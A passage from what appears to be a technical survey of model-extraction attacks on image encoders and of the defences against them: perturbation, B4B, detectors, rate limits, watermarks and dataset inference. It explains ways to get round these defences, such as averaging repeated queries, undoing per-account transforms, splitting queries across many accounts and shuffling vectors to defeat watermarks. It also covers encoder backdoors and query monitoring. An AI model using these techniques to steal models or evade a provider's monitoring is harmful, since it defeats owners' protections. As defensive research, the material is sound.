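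When the CIFAR10 encoder has a length limit of 3, the thief loses 8 points and the customer gains almost 2. The customer's gain may be chance, but Dziedzic and colleagues also saw small gains from random noise and suggest that it can act as a regulariser, which discourages a classifier from fitting its training data too closely. An attacker who trained an encoder on the same 2,500 surrogate images without querying the provider would reach 71.40% on traffic signs, slightly more than the stolen copy's 71.12%. Here the defence removed the whole benefit of the theft without harming customers. It didn't do so for the other two encoders, where the thief lost 0.9 and 5.3 points under the same limit and the customer lost 1.4 and 5.6.

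Poisoning also works much better than rounding for the same harm to customers. *Model Privacy* (2025), which sets out a general theory of model stealing, argues that defences can be compared fairly only when they harm customers equally. It scores how much the gap between the true and altered answers to each query matters to the customer, and defines the customer's utility loss as the expected average of these scores. A provider can always reduce this loss by making smaller changes, so a defence is better only if it protects more at the same loss.

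Rounding to one decimal and poisoning with a limit of 0.03 per number have similar effects on customers, whose accuracies under the two differ by less than 2 points on every encoder. On the Food101 encoder, customers get 70.13% with rounding and 69.59% with poisoning, while the thief gets 78.73% and 69.93%. The thief also does worse with poisoning than with rounding on the STL10 encoder, by about 10 points, and on the CIFAR10 encoder, by about 6. The direction of the changes therefore matters a great deal, as expected from the averaging argument.

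With limits of 0.05 or more on the change to each number, the thief does worse than the customer on all three encoders. On the CIFAR10 encoder, a limit of 0.05 lowers the thief's accuracy by 23 points and the customer's by 10. The customer is left with 70.75%, slightly less than the 71.40% that anyone could get by training on 2,500 pictures. On the other two encoders, the customer is worse off still. The protected encoder is therefore no longer worth paying for, at least for this task.

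The table also shows that distance is a poor measure of harm to customers. If each of the 512 numbers can change by at most 0.05, the total length of the change is at most $0.05\sqrt{512} \approx 1.13$. On the CIFAR10 encoder, the customer lost 10 points under this limit, but only 0.2 when the total length could be as high as 5. This may be because the change under a length limit is proportional to $r$, so it falls mostly on the few features where the stand-in's error is largest. A limit per number spreads the change evenly, including over small features that the customer's classifier may need.

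### Noise that shifts every vector the same way

Dziedzic and colleagues also report a simple test that favours perturbation, in which noise lowered the thief's accuracy by up to 10% and customers' accuracy by only about 1% to 2%. This gap appeared when the noise had a mean of 10, which raised every number in every vector by about 10.

| Standard deviation | Customer, mean 10 | Thief, mean 10 | Customer, mean 0 | Thief, mean 0 |
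|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 67.1 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 66.3 |
| 1 | 65.7 | 56.9 | 63.9 | 64.8 |
| 2 | 67.9 | 56.8 | 67.2 | 66.5 |
| 3 | 64.0 | 56.9 | 65.0 | 65.5 |
| 4 | 62.2 | 55.8 | 63.1 | 63.4 |

When the added noise has a mean of 10, the thief loses more than 9 points at the lowest noise level and almost nothing more as the noise grows. This suggests that the constant shift, rather than the randomness, causes nearly all of the loss. A customer's classifier can cancel the shift by adjusting one constant per class, but the copy has to learn to reproduce it. Adding 10 to each of 512 numbers moves a vector by $10\sqrt{512} \approx 226$, whereas the vectors of two independently trained CIFAR10 encoders were only 34.1 apart in another test by Dziedzic and colleagues. The shift therefore dominates the squared error, and the differences between pictures make up only a small part of the copy's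 training signal.

An attacker who looked at the returned vectors would notice that every number was about 10 too high. They could remove the shift by subtracting the average of all the stored vectors from each one. This would also remove the average of the true vectors, but the attacker's own classifier can make up for any constant. The remaining noise has a mean of zero, and such noise gave the provider no advantage in the same experiment. Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker was non-adaptive, meaning that it made no attempt to work around the defence.

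The same reservation applies to the poisoning results of Liu and colleagues, whose attacker also trained on the altered vectors without trying to restore them. *BESA* has since found that an attacker can partly restore vectors altered by perturbation defences, and that doing so raised the accuracy of stolen encoders by up to 24.63%.

### One vector for two purposes

If an alteration leaves customers' classifiers as accurate as before, a perfect copy of the altered encoder would support equally accurate classifiers, because it would return the same vectors. Removing information from the vectors can't protect the encoder without also harming customers who need that information. A defence therefore has to make the vectors hard to imitate while keeping them easy to use.

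A provider can alter the output of an ordinary classifier more freely than that of an encoder. If the true probabilities for a picture are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the API can return 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. A customer who only wants the most likely label still gets the same one, while a thief who trains on the probabilities learns false values. An encoder's output has no part that is safe to change in this way, because any of its numbers may matter to some customer's task.

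Dziedzic and colleagues work out what a poisoning defence would need if it protected customers explicitly instead of just limiting the size of the change. Let $y$ be the true vector and $\tilde{y}$ the altered one. Let $F$ be a stand-in for the attacker's copy, with weights $\theta$ and loss $L$, and $G$ a stand-in for a customer's classifier, with weights $\phi$ and loss $J$. The provider has to choose $\tilde{y}$ to achieve two things at once:

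$$\min_{\tilde{y}}\; \mathrm{sim}\big(\nabla_\theta L(F(x), y),\; \nabla_\theta L(F(x), \tilde{y})\big)$$

$$\max_{\tilde{y}}\; \mathrm{sim}\big(\nabla_\phi J(G(y), t),\; \nabla_\phi J(G(\tilde{y}), t)\big)$$

A gradient, written $\nabla$, gives the direction in which training adjusts a network's weights, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity, for example cosine similarity. The first line sends the copy's training in the wrong direction, while the second keeps the training of the customer's classifier going in the right direction.

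The second line contains $t$, the correct label for the customer's picture, but the provider doesn't have this label. It doesn't know whether the customer is sorting traffic signs or bird species, and the same picture may have different labels for different customers. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest that the provider could make customers declare their task in advance or could allow for many possible tasks at once. The more tasks it allows for, the fewer changes it can make without harming any of them. The provider would also have to solve this double problem for every query.

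Newer defences still face a conflict between usefulness to customers and resistance to theft. *MISLEADER* (2025) trains a replacement model on a single objective that combines the two, with a weight that sets the balance between them. But it protects models that return predictions rather than feature vectors, and its measure of usefulness relies on correct labels. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) warns that output perturbation must be carefully calibrated to disrupt theft without spoiling the service. *Let Them Steal* (2026), a paper on protecting language models, describes a trade-off between accuracy and security and considers such defences hard to deploy where customers care about quality.

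Serving customers and stopping thieves conflict this sharply because the provider treats all users the same. If it could tell customers from thieves and treat them differently, for example by adding noise scaled to each user's behaviour, the same vector would no longer have to do both.

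## Can a provider slow down thieves without harming customers?

A provider can slow down thieves to some extent without harming customers. The best-tested method, B4B, adds more noise to a user's vectors as that user's queries become more varied. In its developers' tests, it ruined a copy made from 100,000 varied images and lowered customers' accuracy by less than one percentage point. But each customer in those tests had one narrow task, and the thief sent far more images than the cheapest attacks need. At the published settings, B4B would add almost no noise for a thief who sent 2,500 images, and it would add the noise meant for thieves to the vectors of a customer with a large, varied photo collection.

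### How B4B measures what a user has seen

Dubiński and colleagues observe that an encoder gives similar vectors to pictures from the same task. Photographs of clothing fall in one small region of the feature space (the set of vectors the encoder can return), and house numbers fall in another. A thief who wants to copy the whole encoder needs vectors from many regions.

To track how much of the feature space a user's queries have reached, the provider divides the space into 4,096 buckets using locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar vectors in the same bucket. In a standard version, the provider picks 12 random directions and checks whether each vector points with or against each of them. The 12 yes-or-no answers have $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ possible combinations, one for each bucket. For each account, the provider only has to remember which buckets the returned vectors have fallen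 into. The share of buckets filled is the user's coverage.

The number of buckets affects what share of them the queries fill. With 256 buckets, ImageNet pictures filled them all after about 50,000 queries, but with 16,384, coverage never passed 40%. With 4,096, pictures from each downstream task filled less than 30% after 50,000 queries, while ImageNet pictures filled about 80% after 100,000.

### Noise that grows with coverage

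The provider adds random noise to each vector before returning it. If $c$ is the user's coverage, the noise has the standard deviation

$$\sigma = \lambda\left(e^{\ln(\alpha/\lambda)\, c/\beta} - 1\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the coverage that the provider considers too high, $\alpha$ is approximately the noise at that point, and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the noise low for users with lower coverage. With the published settings of $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, the formula becomes $\sigma = 10^{-6}(10^{7.5c} - 1)$.

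| Coverage | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 0.006 |
| 67% | 0.1 |
| 80% | 1 |

The noise grows about tenfold with every 13-percentage-point increase in coverage. In the constant-noise test, noise of 0.1 made almost no difference to customers or thieves, so users should notice very little effect from the noise while their coverage is below about two-thirds.

The settings depend on the encoder. For DINO, with its much larger vectors, Dubiński and colleagues raised $\alpha$ to 1,000 and lowered $\beta$ to 0.6. They acknowledge that this tuning is hard to automate.

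Dubiński and colleagues suggest that, besides adding noise, a provider could penalise users with higher fees, computational puzzles, waiting times, or a requirement to reserve disk space. A fee leaves the vectors accurate, so a customer mistaken for a thief would get a larger bill instead of worse results.

### A different transformation for each account

Because B4B measures coverage per account, a thief could open several accounts (sybil accounts) and send a narrow set of pictures from each. The provider transforms each account's vectors in a different, secret way to make them harder to combine. It can multiply them by a matrix and add a constant vector (an affine transformation), shuffle their numbers, insert constants, or convert each vector into a string of ones and zeros.

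Customers who train linear classifiers lose almost no accuracy from most of these transformations, because a linear classifier can adapt to any invertible linear change. On CIFAR10, accuracy was 90.41% without a transformation and at least 90.18% with affine transformations, shuffling and padding. Conversion to ones and zeros is the hardest for a thief to undo, but it also harms customers the most, lowering their accuracy on house numbers by 7 points with the SimSiam encoder and 11 with DINO.

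These tests leave out customers who use the vectors for search, where an affine transformation can change which picture is nearest. Shuffling is safe for search because it preserves the distances between vectors.

A thief can undo an affine transformation by sending some of the same pictures from two accounts. Suppose each vector is a single number $x$, and the provider returns $2x + 1$ to one account and $5x - 3$ to the other. Two shared pictures might produce 3 and 5 in the first account and 2 and 7 in the second. The slope between these points is 2.5, so multiplying any answer from the first account by 2.5 and subtracting 5.5 gives the second account's answer. For vectors of 2,048 numbers, 2,049 suitable shared pictures are enough if there is no noise. The thief therefore has to send extra queries for each additional account but can still use it.

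### What happened to customers and thieves

Dubiński and colleagues tested the full defence on a SimSiam encoder trained on ImageNet. The table shows accuracy in per cent. LAION is a huge collection of pictures from the web.

| User | Queries | CIFAR10, no defence | CIFAR10, B4B | SVHN, no defence | SVHN, B4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Whole task | 90.41 | 90.24 | 75.47 | 74.96 |
| Thief, ImageNet pictures | 50,000 | 65.2 | 35.72 | 63.1 | 19.74 |
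| Thief, ImageNet pictures | 100,000 | 68.1 | 12.01 | 61.5 | 19.96 |
| Thief, LAION pictures | 100,000 | 64.92 | 40.96 | 59.02 | 34.43 |
| Thief, two accounts | 2 × 50,000 | – | 39.56 | – | 23.41 |
| Thief, six accounts | 6 × 16,700 | – | 26.62 | – | 24.32 |

Customers lost 0.17 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR10, while a thief who made 100,000 ImageNet queries ended up close to guessing. This is much better than adding constant noise for all users. Results were similar on DINO, where customers' accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 94.51% to 94.25% and the accuracy of a thief with 100,000 queries fell from 75.07% to 19.27%.

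B4B would hinder a careful thief less than the 12.01% accuracy after 100,000 queries suggests. It adds more noise as queries accumulate, and the thief's copy was 35.72% accurate with only 50,000 queries. A thief with 100,000 answers would therefore do better to discard the later half. They could tell when the answers were getting worse by resending one picture from time to time and comparing the vectors.

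It's also unclear how much of the damage came from the noise. ImageNet pictures reach 80% coverage only after about 100,000 queries, so by the formula a thief who makes 50,000 should never face noise above 1. Yet this thief lost as much accuracy on CIFAR10 as one facing constant noise of 10. The affine transformation may have caused part of the loss, because the thief's InfoNCE loss compares the directions of vectors, and adding a constant vector to all of them makes their directions more alike. A thief could reduce that effect by subtracting the average vector. Dubiński and colleagues don't report the effects of the noise and the transformation separately for thieves.

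The poor result for six accounts may also partly reflect how the thief fitted the conversion between accounts. Each account had lower coverage than a single account with 50,000 queries, so its vectors should have been less noisy, but the copy was worse. Dubiński and colleagues blame conversion errors. Their thief spent 10,000 queries per account on shared pictures, so ten accounts with 10,000 queries each would have had none left for new pictures. Solving for the conversion directly might need far fewer queries.

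### Customers who look like thieves

B4B works only if honest customers send a narrow range of images. In the tests, each customer sent images from one dataset with ten classes. A company that indexes a stock-photo library, or an online shop with thousands of kinds of product, would send something much closer to ImageNet or LAION, the collections Dubiński and colleagues used for their thieves. A customer who sent 100,000 varied photographs would reach about 80% coverage and get the same noise as a thief.

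The defence could also harm a customer with several narrow tasks. Dubiński and colleagues show that different tasks occupy separate parts of the feature space, which makes a single task easy to recognise but also means that a customer's coverage grows with each task. If three tasks each filled 27% of the buckets without overlapping, they would fill 81% together, and the customer's vectors would have noise of more than 1, although none of the tasks would have caused a problem alone. Resetting the count every month would help such a customer, but it would also help a patient thief.

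The provider can't tighten the settings much without affecting customers with narrow tasks. With $\beta$ at 30%, the customer's accuracy on CIFAR10 fell to 88.1%. A lower $\beta$ adds more noise at every level of coverage, but it didn't consistently lower the thief's results. With 50,000 queries, the thief reached 35.72% with $\beta$ at 80%, 15.52% at 50%, and 30.82% at 30%.

*BESA* makes the related objection that an "anomalous query" is hard to define in practice. B4B avoids judging single queries, but the provider still has to decide how varied a customer's queries may be.

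### Thieves who look like customers

Dubiński and colleagues tested B4B only against thieves who sent at least 50,000 queries, but StolenEncoder copied small encoders with 2,500 to 5,250 images and Clarifai's service with 5,000. A thief with 2,500 queries can fill at most 2,500 of the 4,096 buckets, or 61%. At that coverage B4B adds noise of 0.04, well below the harmless level of 0.1, so the penalty would probably not hurt the copy.

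The bound is less useful for 5,000 pictures, which could in principle fill every bucket. However, a thief with 5,000 photographs would probably stay well below the level at which the noise matters, because real photographs cluster. Reaching 80% coverage took about 100,000 ImageNet pictures, whereas about 6,600 would be enough if they were spread evenly at random.

Larger attacks are more exposed to B4B. Liu and colleagues used 64,058 images to copy Google's ImageNet encoder and 113,000 to copy CLIP, so B4B should affect attacks of this size unless the thief splits the queries among accounts. Even without the defence, the stolen copy in the B4B tests was fairly weak, scoring 68.1% compared with the original's 90.41%. In earlier work on a SimSiam encoder, Dziedzic and colleagues reached 80.0% with the same loss and 250,000 queries. The B4B tests don't include StolenEncoder, Cont-Steal or RDA,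 which all make better use of each image.

Some thieves want an encoder for only one kind of data. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists thieves who target a single domain or dataset alongside those who want the whole model. The paper studies models that process networks of connected items, but thieves of image encoders have the same choice. A thief who wants an encoder only for house numbers can query it with house numbers and look exactly like a customer.

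Only one published test of B4B comes from outside its developers. In a 2026 attack, Xiao and colleagues copied an encoder protected by B4B, and the copy performed almost as well as the original, which is a serious result for the defence. Wu and colleagues tested RDA against random noise, top-k, rounding and a watermark, but not against a defence that treats users differently, as B4B does.

### Averaging away the penalty

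A thief who has already reached high coverage can send each picture several times, which fills no new buckets, and average the answers. If the provider draws fresh noise each time, averaging 100 answers reduces noise of 1 to an error of 0.1, which the earlier test suggests is harmless. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test this, but two later studies tried it on other kinds of models.

*ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2026) adapts B4B to graph encoders, which return vectors for the items in a network, such as papers in a citation network. The provider counts how many communities of closely linked items a user has queried, whereas B4B counts buckets. The noise follows the same formula as in B4B. In one test on a network of research papers, the defence cut a copy's accuracy from 87.26% to 31.96%. Customers who stayed within one community got 87% to 89% accuracy, compared with the target's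 90.04%.

Repeating each query up to 200 times barely helped the thief. With 2,000 repetitions, the copy was still about 14% less accurate than without the defence. A thief who knew the communities did better by querying mostly within one of them, reaching 55.17% accuracy.

ADAGE penalised thieves after only a couple of hundred queries, because those were enough to reach many communities. An image provider could use fewer buckets to catch smaller thefts, but customers would then fill them sooner too. ADAGE's developers accept that honest users with varied queries may face stronger penalties. Two of the three developers also worked on B4B, so ADAGE isn't an independent check on the idea.

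Averaging was much more effective against a defence that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Caliber*. The defence protects models that return a score for each possible answer, and it adds noise only for accounts that a separate detector has flagged. On an image classifier with 100 classes, the noise cut a copy's accuracy from 60.5% to 50.0%. When the thief sent every picture 16 times and averaged the results, the copy's accuracy recovered to 60.4%.

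The provider can block simple repetition by deriving the noise from the picture, so that the same picture always gets the same noise. With this change, 16 repetitions left the thief at 50.3%. But as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the thief can instead send slightly altered pictures, each of which gets its own noise. Image encoders are especially vulnerable to this attack because their vectors change little when someone crops or flips a picture, and RDA already averages ten altered versions of each image.

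Caliber harms a wrongly flagged customer less than a ban would. If the provider sets the noise to preserve 75% of the model's accuracy, the customer can still use the service. But Caliber sets the amount of noise using the gap between the two highest class scores, which an encoder doesn't produce. An encoder provider would need another way to predict how much a given amount of noise would harm its customers, whose tasks it doesn't know.

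### Looking for suspicious queries

Other defences look for signs of theft in the queries. PRADA, a detector from 2019, checks whether the distances between an account's queries follow a bell curve. Many early attacks generated artificial pictures by repeatedly altering a few real ones, which produces an unusual pattern of distances. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that PRADA doesn't work against attacks that use only natural pictures, and such pictures are enough to steal an encoder.

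In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) queried a CIFAR10 classifier with CIFAR100 photographs, as a thief might. The detector PRADA gave the thief and customers scores that were hard to tell apart. Their own detector, also called D-ADD, compares an account's recent queries with the training data and returns random labels when the two differ too much. It relies on the model's predicted classes, which an encoder doesn't provide.

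D-ADD also assumes that customers' pictures resemble the training data more than a thief's do. For a general encoder, the opposite could easily be true. A thief can use the same kind of everyday photographs that the provider trained on, while an honest customer, such as a hospital, might send X-rays. Dziedzic and colleagues argue more generally that almost any picture could be a legitimate query, because an encoder serves so many tasks.

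One proposed test suits encoders. Some attacks query several altered versions of the same picture, so the provider can store a user's past answers and check whether the answer to a new query closely matches an old one. The comparison works better on the outputs of the projection head, which the provider still has, because they vary less when someone alters a picture. The test should catch Cont-Steal and RDA but would miss StolenEncoder, which sends each picture once. It might also flag a customer who sends video frames or several photographs of the same product.

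### Puzzles and rate limits

A provider can also require users to do extra computation for each query. In 2022, Adam Dziedzic and others proposed calibrated proof of work, which does this for classifiers. Before reading an answer, the user has to find an ending for a given string so that the string's hash, a seemingly random number computed from the text, starts with a set number of zeros in binary. The only practical method is trial and error, and each extra zero doubles the expected work. The provider can therefore require more zeros from users whose queries seem to reveal more about the model.

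The difficulty of these puzzles is hard to set for encoders. For a classifier, the provider can estimate how much a query reveals from the probabilities in the answer, or from how a group of separately trained models vote on it. An encoder returns a feature vector, which contains no probabilities or votes. Dziedzic and colleagues consider measuring the complexity of the picture instead, but this is unrelated to how much the model reveals. Dubiński and colleagues suggest using B4B's coverage, which would provide the missing estimate but would also give the hardest puzzles to customers with varied photographs.

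Giving everyone the same puzzle would hurt customers more than thieves, because honest use can require far more queries than theft. If each query required a one-second puzzle, the 5,000 queries used to copy Clarifai's encoder would take 83 minutes of computing. The 291,128 queries a customer needs for the four downstream tasks of Liu and colleagues would take 81 hours.

Rate limits can also delay an honest customer more than a thief. With a limit of 5,000 queries a day, a thief could finish the Clarifai attack in one day, while the honest customer would need more than 58 days. The same limit would stretch Cont-Steal's 250,000 queries over 50 days, but it would also push thieves towards attacks that reuse the answers to earlier queries. Limits and puzzles can still protect the service from floods of requests.

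### Thieves with many accounts

Every defence that judges one account at a time has trouble with thieves who use many. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tested PRADA on an image classifier in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, and it detected nothing once the thief rotated among enough accounts. Anthropic has reported campaigns to copy language models that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total, according to Khilar (2026) in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*.

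Khilar studied whether a provider could detect such a group from its queries alone, using real chat logs with 50 thief-controlled accounts hidden among ordinary users. Monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost nothing. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts with queries on similar topics caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks. But when the thief's accounts made up 2.5% of the total or less, no detector worked well while keeping false alarms low. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 thief-controlled accounts would be only 0.05% of the total.

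The main difficulty is that honest users also act in groups. A company may test a model from several accounts at once, and when Khilar simulated this, the alarm went off in about 80% of weeks. Better software can't fully solve this problem. Suppose a group of customers that behaves exactly like the thief's accounts appears in a share $\pi$ of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share $\alpha$ of weeks. Then the chance of catching the thief in a given week is at most $\alpha/\pi$. If such customers appear in 20% of weeks and the provider accepts false alarms in 1%, that chance is at most 5%. The argument applies equally to pictures.

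Two other defences from 2026 work without finding the accounts, but neither suits image encoders well. *FlowGuard* (2026) checks each query by its content alone, so splitting queries among accounts makes no difference. It protects intrusion detectors in energy systems from thieves who send artificial data. A filter like this would have little to detect if a thief sent ordinary photographs to an image encoder.

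The second comes from Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*. A model that generates text or pictures starts each answer from random numbers. The provider gives different accounts the same random numbers when they make similar requests, so a thief with many accounts collects many similar answers. Each account still gets answers as varied as before. In one test, training on the stolen answers raised a small language model's score on school mathematics from 43.59% to 73.39% without the defence, and only to 62.72% with it. An image encoder normally uses no random numbers when it answers, so the provider has nothing to coordinate.

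Identity checks address the problem more directly. The ADAGE paper suggests that a trusted third party could confirm that each person has only one account. Knowing some of a campaign's accounts also helps. Khilar gave the monitor 30% of them, as a provider might identify from payment or device records, and it found 96% to 100% of all the campaign's accounts. This test assumed that the provider knew how many accounts the campaign had. For image encoders, such checks would help most against attacks that need tens of thousands of pictures, because a thief who needs only 2,500 can send them all from one account in their own name.

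## Can an owner prove that an encoder was copied?

An owner can sometimes get strong statistical evidence of copying, but no published test covers every kind of theft. The two main methods are watermarking and dataset inference. A watermark is a hidden behaviour that the owner builds into the encoder before selling access, hoping that copies will inherit it. Dataset inference requires no change to the encoder and tests the suspect encoder's vectors for traces of the owner's private training images. In published tests, one watermark almost vanished when an attacker copied the encoder, while another survived in copies made by the kind of attack its designers had prepared for.

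### Why an ordinary backdoor disappears

Sha and colleagues tested a watermark based on BadEncoder, a method for planting a backdoor in an encoder. The backdoor makes a downstream classifier give the wrong answer when a picture contains a small pattern, called the trigger. The watermark rate is how often the trigger works. Sha and colleagues planted the backdoor in a CIFAR10 encoder, then copied the encoder with their own contrastive attack, Cont-Steal.

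| Downstream task | Target encoder | Copy | Clean encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.998 | 0.130 | 0.095 |
| STL10 | 0.999 | 0.034 | 0.111 |
| SVHN | 0.999 | 0.303 | 0.103 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.999 | 0.061 | 0.099 |

On CIFAR10, the rate fell from 0.998 in the target encoder to 0.130 in the copy, close to the 0.095 of a clean encoder that never had the watermark. On two other tasks, the copy scored below the clean encoder. Only the house-number result suggests part of the watermark may have survived.

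This is probably because the attacker sends ordinary pictures without the trigger. The target's outputs therefore reveal very little about how it responds to the trigger, and the copy isn't trained to reproduce that response. But BadEncoder was designed as an attack, so this result doesn't rule out watermarks designed to survive copying.

### SSLGuard rehearses the theft

*SSLGuard* (Cong, He and Zhang, 2022) describes a watermark that the owner prepares by simulating a theft. The owner starts with a finished encoder and keeps three things secret: a random vector of 256 numbers, 100 verification pictures with a trigger covering 35% of each, and a decoder, which is a small network that turns a feature vector into another vector of 256 numbers. For the verification pictures, the decoder's output should point in the same direction as the secret vector if the feature vectors come from the watermarked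 encoder or a copy of it, but not if they come from an unrelated encoder.

The training repeats three steps:

1. A "shadow" encoder learns to imitate the watermarked encoder on ordinary pictures, as a thief's copy would.
2. The program adjusts the trigger and the decoder so that the secret vector comes out of both the watermarked encoder and the shadow encoder, but not out of the original, clean encoder.
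3. The program adjusts the watermarked encoder to strengthen its response to the trigger while keeping its vectors for ordinary pictures close to the clean encoder's.

The second step is the main difference from an ordinary backdoor. The owner searches for a trigger that already works on a copy, rather than choosing one and hoping that copies react to it.

To check a suspect encoder $f$, the owner computes the watermark rate

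$$\mathrm{WR} = \frac{1}{|D_v|}\sum_{x \in D_v} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{sim}(G(f(x)), k) > 0.5\big]$$

where $D_v$ is the set of verification pictures, $G$ the decoder, $k$ the secret vector and $\mathrm{sim}$ cosine similarity. The owner claims the encoder if the rate is above 0.5. Two random directions in a space of 256 dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle. Their cosine similarity has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{256} \approx 0.06$, so a value of 0.5 is eight standard deviations away. (The 100 pictures aren't 100 independent pieces of evidence, though, because they all contain the same trigger.)

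Cong and colleagues watermarked three public ImageNet encoders and stole each one in three ways. The watermark rate was between 0.90 and 1.00 in all nine copies. They then repeated one of the attacks on encoders watermarked without the shadow encoder, which simulates a stolen copy during watermarking. The rate was 0.00 in all three copies, so the watermark survives stealing because of this simulation. Watermarking lowered the SimCLR encoder's accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of four downstream tasks, and took 11 to 18 hours on one GPU.

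A watermark designed to survive copying survives it much better than an ordinary backdoor, at least against the attack it was designed for. The shadow encoder and all three attacks used STL10 pictures and a cosine loss. One attack used the other half of the collection and another used a larger network, but none used a contrastive loss or a different kind of picture, so it's unclear whether the watermark would survive Cont-Steal.

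### A watermark that needs only labels

SSLGuard works only if the owner can get the suspect encoder's feature vectors. If a thief builds the copy into a product, such as an app that names traffic signs, the product may return only labels. *SSL-WM* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a watermark designed for this situation.

They train the encoder to give nearly the same vector to every picture that has a certain pattern on it, whatever else the picture shows. If $x \oplus w$ is picture $x$ with the pattern added, the extra loss is

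$$L_{wm} = -\sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{sim}\big(f(x_i \oplus w),\, f(x_j \oplus w)\big)$$

Any downstream classifier will then tend to put all the marked pictures in one class. The owner doesn't need to know in advance which class this will be or which classes the thief will use. The training pictures come from several unrelated collections to help the effect carry over to new tasks.

The check uses Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread. With ten classes, the entropy is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits if every class is equally common and 0 if all the answers are the same. The owner measures the entropy for several batches of unmarked pictures and for one marked batch. The outlier index is the gap between the marked batch's entropy and the median entropy of all the batches, divided by 1.4826 times the batches' median distance from that median. An index above 3 counts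 as proof of copying.

Suppose four unmarked batches have entropies of 3.28, 3.30, 3.31 and 3.32 bits, and the marked batch has 0.40. The median of all five is 3.30 and the median distance from it is 0.02, so the index is $2.90/(1.4826 \times 0.02) \approx 98$. The index measures how unusual the marked batch is, not how strongly the pattern affects the classifier. If the marked batch had 3.20 bits, the index would still be about 3.4, even though the answers would be spread almost evenly.

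In 22 tests on image and text encoders, the index was at least 3.67 for watermarked encoders and at most 1.22 for unmarked ones. Accuracy fell by 0.41% on average, although one encoder lost 5.7 points on traffic signs. The watermark also survived when a simulated thief retrained every layer of a stolen encoder for a new task.

However, Lv and colleagues assume that the thief has taken the encoder itself, for example through an insider or malware, and leave theft through an API to future work. Their mark is a kind of backdoor, and they don't simulate a theft as SSLGuard does, so the mark could disappear for the same reason as the mark that Sha and colleagues tested.

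Lv and colleagues also report that SSLGuard fails on three of four downstream tasks, but they tested it with their own label-based check. Their result shows that SSLGuard can't handle a suspect that returns only labels, which it wasn't designed to do.

### Hiding a private augmentation in every vector

Because an attacker never sends the trigger that some watermarks rely on, Dziedzic and colleagues proposed a watermark without one in their 2022 paper on defending encoders. The owner picks an augmentation that the normal training doesn't use, such as rotation, and trains the encoder to reveal it. The owner rotates each picture once by 0 to 180 degrees and once by 180 to 360 degrees. A small network, the augmentation predictor, learns to tell from the encoder's output vector which range the rotation came from. The encoder trains on this task alongside its usual contrastive one.

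The owner hopes that a copy will inherit this sensitivity because it affects the vectors of ordinary pictures. To check a suspect encoder, the owner runs rotated training pictures through it and gives the resulting vectors to the predictor. A separately trained encoder scored about 50%, the same as guessing. Copies scored between 54% and 64% when made without rotated queries, and up to 79% when made with them.

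Dziedzic and colleagues used a t-test to calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a difference this large if the suspect were no better than an honest encoder.

| Target encoder | Queries | Effect size | t-value | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 10,000 | 0.07 | 9.81 | $6.3 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| CIFAR10 | 50,000 | 0.11 | 15 | $1.3 \times 10^{-21}$ |
| SVHN | 10,000 | 0.06 | 8.22 | $2.6 \times 10^{-11}$ |
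| SVHN | 50,000 | 0.09 | 10.64 | $3 \times 10^{-15}$ |

These p-values are tiny although the effects are small, which can happen when the test uses many pictures. Suppose a copy recognises the rotation 57% of the time and an encoder that was not copied 50%. With 100 test pictures, the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{100} = 0.05$, so the copy's score is 1.4 standard errors above chance and the p-value is about 0.08. With 1,000 pictures, the same score is 4.4 standard errors above chance and the p-value is about 0.000005.

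Using more pictures also makes small errors in the assumption about honest encoders matter more. If an honest encoder happened to score 52%, a test with 10,000 pictures would put it four standard errors above chance, with a p-value of about 0.00003, and the owner would wrongly conclude that it was copied. Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on honest encoders not revealing the private augmentation.

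They also assume that a thief can't guess the augmentation and remove it without about as much work as training from scratch. But a thief may not need to remove it. The predictor was trained on the target's vectors, in which each number has a fixed position. A thief who rearranges the numbers into a fixed secret order should be able to disrupt the predictor without affecting customers who train linear classifiers.

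The owner could train a new predictor on the suspect's vectors, but an encoder that was not copied might then also score above 50%, because ordinary SimCLR vectors contain clear information about rotation.

SSLGuard's decoder has the same weakness in principle. Cong and colleagues tested it against noisy and truncated vectors, but not shuffled ones.

### Traces of the training data

Dataset inference relies on a network usually behaving slightly differently on the pictures it was trained on than on other pictures. Because a copy learns to imitate the original network, it may inherit some of this difference even if the thief never had the training pictures.

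The usual test for a copied classifier measures how far pictures are from the boundaries between classes. Encoders don't have such boundaries, so Dziedzic and colleagues first compared losses and distances between vectors, but found almost no signal. The p-value was between 0.79 and 1.0 in all four of their tests on self-supervised encoders, compared with below 0.03 in most of the tests on ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The researchers suggest that encoders overfit less because their training uses stronger augmentation.

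A second paper from the same group found a stronger signal. Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, look at how the vectors of many pictures are distributed instead of testing pictures one at a time. A neutral arbitrator carries out the test:

1. Split the owner's private training pictures into two parts, and set aside test pictures from the same source that the owner never used for training.
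2. Run the first part through the suspect encoder and fit a Gaussian mixture model to the vectors. This model describes their distribution as a sum of bell-shaped clouds, 10 for the small encoders and 50 for the ImageNet one.
3. Use the model to calculate how probable the vectors of the second part are, and do the same for the test pictures.
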